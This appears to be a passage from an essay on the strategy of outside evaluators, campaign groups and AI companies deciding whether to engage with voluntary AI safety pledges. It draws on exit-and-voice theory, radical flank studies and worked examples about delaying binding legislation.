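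Outsiders who depend on access to an AI company find it hard to threaten to leave. An evaluator that leaves loses data it cannot get anywhere else, and perhaps the work that attracts its staff and donors. The company loses one respected name and may be able to find another. Both sides know this, so the company can listen politely to the evaluator's complaints without acting on them.

In a later article, *Exit Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled that he had generally assumed that members lost nothing by leaving unless they were loyal, while speaking up took time, effort and perhaps money. For an embedded evaluator, nearly the opposite is true. Raising a concern at a weekly meeting is easy, while leaving may end a research programme. Such an evaluator will probably complain often and leave rarely, so its complaints will carry less weight.

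Hirschman also came to think that the effort of using voice can turn into a benefit, because people may value taking part for its own sake. A seat on an advisory board brings interesting conversations, some prestige and a feeling of influence. Its members may therefore stay long after anyone has stopped acting on their advice.

Hirschman's book discusses a similar problem among American officials who doubted the Vietnam War. James Thomson, who had worked in the Johnson administration, described how colleagues came to treat doubters as official dissenters. Everyone knew what they would say and could discount it in advance. The dissenters felt they had done their duty, and the president could feel he had heard both sides. An official could also reason that the policy would be even worse without him. That argument seems stronger as the policy gets worse, so anyone who relies on it may never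 find the right moment to leave.

### Cooperative and confrontational groups

An outsider's influence also depends on what other outsiders are doing. Lyon, who edited the research collection *Good Cop/Bad Cop* (2010), calls environmental groups that work with companies "good cops" and those that threaten them "bad cops". The Environmental Defense Fund played good cop when it helped McDonald's get rid of foam burger boxes, and the Rainforest Action Network played bad cop in a two-year campaign against Home Depot, which agreed in 1999 to phase out wood from endangered forests.

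*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) argues that cooperative and confrontational groups can help each other. A cooperative group offers a company its expertise and some protection from attack. The more harm a confrontational group threatens, the more that protection is worth, so the cooperative group can ask for more in return.

In an online experiment, volunteers played two internet advertising firms and two privacy groups, one cooperative and one confrontational. The cooperative group could work with only one firm, and the confrontational group would attack the other. Each firm offered to give up some advertising revenue to protect users' privacy. As the threatened harm grew, the firms offered more, and many volunteers playing the cooperative group paid for a stronger campaign by the confrontational one.

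The volunteers also went easier on the firm that already had a basic privacy policy. When both firms faced the same threat, this firm offered slightly less than its rival, but in simulations based on the volunteers' choices, the cooperative group still picked it about two-thirds of the time. Safety researchers may make the same mistake by accepting a smaller improvement from the AI company they like best than they would demand from one they distrust.

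Baron and colleagues intended the experiment to measure how people play these roles, not to test the theory, and its rules guaranteed that a partnership would protect a firm. It therefore does not prove that the theory works outside the laboratory. Critics of engagement also worry about this protection. A company values a respected partner partly because the partner makes other people's criticism look unreasonable. A cooperative group should therefore demand a lot in return for the use of its name, and should not reassure people that the critics are wrong unless it has checked.

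Evidence from real disputes is mixed. Radical groups can help or hurt moderate ones, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. In *The Radical Flank Revisited*, Grandy and Hiatt (2023) studied opposition to American hydroelectric plants from 1987 to 2019, where some opponents filed formal objections and others protested. When regulators had wide discretion, the combination of both tactics was associated with licences taking 90% longer, a delay of about four years. When regulators had little discretion, it was associated with licences coming 33% sooner. Across all cases, there was no clear effect.

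Grandy and Hiatt suggest that the public can blame regulators who have discretion, so those regulators make concessions to moderates to avoid more protests. Regulators with little discretion can point to the law and pass the blame to politicians. AI company executives are more like the first group, because they have almost complete freedom to decide which evaluators to let in and what those evaluators can publish. If the comparison holds, public pressure should help evaluators more in negotiations with companies than in dealings with officials bound by statute.

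Public opinion seems to be a less reliable route. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two experiments with 2,772 people. In the climate activism experiment, average support for a moderate group rose from about 69 to 73 out of 100 when people had first read about a group that used radical tactics. Reading about a group with a radical goal made little difference. So demanding a complete halt may not be enough to make a moderate AI policy look more reasonable.

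Radical tactics are also hard to recommend. In the other experiment, these tactics, which included throwing blood over delivery trucks, reduced support for the group that used them. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Willer and Feinberg had also worked on six experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with the causes themselves. Simpson and colleagues add that their design may have favoured the moderates, since people read about the two groups one after the other and could easily compare them.

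The benefit may not last. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of the road-blocking group Last Generation increased, articles became more favourable to the moderate Fridays for Future in the short term. Comments also became more favourable in left-leaning outlets, but more hostile in right-leaning ones. The researchers found no lasting gain for the moderates.

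Pressure can also drive companies towards an undemanding partner. When supporters of the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for timber, pressed the American timber industry, the industry set up its own Sustainable Forestry Initiative with help from several other campaign groups. Having some groups pressure companies while others negotiate with them works only if the negotiators are prepared to turn down a poor offer.

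### Conditions for engaging

An outsider can make engagement more worthwhile by getting companies to keep a larger share of their promises or by limiting any harm to the prospects for legislation. Publishing the terms of the engagement before work begins helps with both, because it shows the public what the outsider was allowed to see. The outsider should refuse if a company insists on keeping the terms secret, because readers could not tell whether the review was thorough or covered only what the company chose to show.

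Outsiders who praise a scheme should also say what it does not cover, preferably in the same paragraph. An endorser might write that a pledge requires outside testing but sets no limit on risk and lets the company choose the tester. This is more useful to a legislator than a general remark that more work is needed.

The outsider also needs the right to report its main conclusions, say whether the company removed anything important, and disclose its own departure. If the outsider lacks that right, the company has little to fear from a bad result, and leaving is almost useless because nobody learns the reason.

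An outsider's payment should not depend on the outcome. Lyon's example in Resources is the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that endorsed a line of Clorox cleaning products and received 5% of the revenue, which gave critics an obvious reason to doubt its judgement. He adds that an endorsement can increase pollution by raising sales, even if the company makes each bottle more cleanly. To avoid similar doubts about its judgement, an AI evaluator should not accept shares in the company, fees that depend on a release, or contracts that the company renews only after favourable reviews. A fixed fee is better, though the hope of another contract can still influence the result.

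An outsider should set a review date and an exit test before joining, while it is still easy to imagine leaving. The test could be "We will leave if the company has not published its risk report by 30 June, or if it blocks our main conclusion." The company controls both events, and outsiders can see at least the first. This test is better than "We will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously", because people can argue for years about whether that has happened. If the company has a good excuse for missing the June deadline, the outsider can extend it once and publicly explain why.

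At the review, the outsider should ask whether it would accept the same invitation today. The years already spent on the scheme are not a reason to stay. The outsider should compare what staying would add from now on with what leaving would achieve, including any credibility the company would lose and any attention the departure would draw to the need for a law.

People who engage should keep supporting binding rules, both in legislative hearings and on their own websites. This is the most direct way to keep d small, and it may make d negative, since a lawmaker may listen carefully to someone who has seen a voluntary scheme from the inside. Nobody has tested whether this support fully offsets the reassurance that an endorsement provides. An outsider should refuse if a company offers access in return for silence about legislation, because that silence would increase d.

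Each condition an outsider sets makes the company more likely to choose someone less demanding. An outsider who has to compromise can accept a narrower task or less time, because readers can allow for those limits if they know about them. Giving up the right to report findings is worse, because readers may never learn what the outsider found.

### An evaluator with restricted access

Suppose a company offers an evaluator eight weeks with two of its models, but gives it no access to internal messages and may remove confidential details from the report. The evaluator would mainly help by getting the company to keep more of its promises. If it raised the share of promises kept from 50% to 60% in the worked example, the benefit would be 0.6, and joining would be justified only if it cut the chance of a strong law by no more than about 0.6 percentage points.

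That is a small margin if legislators think the company now has full independent oversight. The evaluator can widen the margin by controlling how the company describes the work. The contract should call the work something like "an eight-week test of two models for deception" and let the evaluator publicly correct the company if it claims more. The evaluator should also publish what it asked for and did not get.

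On these terms, the offer is probably worth accepting once if the tests could reveal something outsiders cannot learn from the released models. The evaluator should say what access it expects next time, and leave if the company offers the same restricted terms again without a good reason. It should refuse at the start if the contract forbids it to mention serious redactions or its own departure.

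Refusing achieves less if a less careful evaluator would take the job on the same terms. Evaluators therefore have a reason to agree on common minimum conditions, as more than a hundred researchers and leaders did in September 2026. The risk of being replaced is a weak reason for a single good evaluator to accept bad terms, because its reputation would give those terms more credibility than a less careful evaluator's would.

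### A campaign group with a pledge to endorse

A campaign group in this position usually has less to gain. If the companies have already agreed on the wording, the group cannot improve the template. Its support might raise the share of promises kept from 50% to 51%, which is worth 0.06 in the example. If its support also lowered the chance of a strong law by even 0.1 percentage points, the harm would outweigh that benefit.

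The group should normally decline to endorse the finished text, but it can still welcome a useful clause and monitor whether companies follow it. It should say what would change its mind, so that the companies have something to act on. For example, it could ask them to let an outside body choose the auditors, or to publish every audit within 60 days.

If the companies ask for a group's endorsement before the text is final, and badly want its name, the group can offer its support in return for specific changes and refuse if it doesn't get them. It may also have more reason to endorse a pledge when a strong law is almost impossible. But a group in the United States should not judge the chances of such a law by Congress alone, because a legislator in California or New York may hear about the endorsement too.

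### A company with a text weaker than its own policy

A company that already does more than a proposed agreement requires gives up little by signing, and may persuade less careful rivals to sign too. If the agreement would collapse without it, the company can claim much of the benefit, and the original limit of 4.6 points is a reasonable guide. If the others will sign anyway, its signature adds very little.

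The last company left to sign has the most bargaining power, because the others want to announce that everyone has joined. But its signature could do more to delay a law than any earlier one, since Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect when a whole industry joined. The company should use its position to ask for a firmer text, such as one that sets a date for the first outside audit and specifies the consequences for a member that misses it.

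If the company signs, it should publish a list of where its own policy goes further than the commitments and promise to keep following that policy. Otherwise its managers may gradually treat the weaker text as the new standard, particularly when a rival that meets only the minimum starts to outcompete it. The company should also ask for a law that would bind it, and make sure its lobbyists and trade associations do not oppose that law.

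A company can't meet the condition about contingent payment, because it profits from its own products and may profit from weak rules. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to actions that put it at some disadvantage, such as supporting a specific bill with penalties, than to statements supporting regulation in general.

Leaving is also harder for a company than for a campaigner. If a company withdraws from an agreement because the terms are too weak, many people will assume it found them too strict. It should therefore explain its reservations when it signs and give the date by which it expects the agreement to improve. If it later leaves, it can show that it is acting on those reservations. It should also keep the safeguards that the agreement required.
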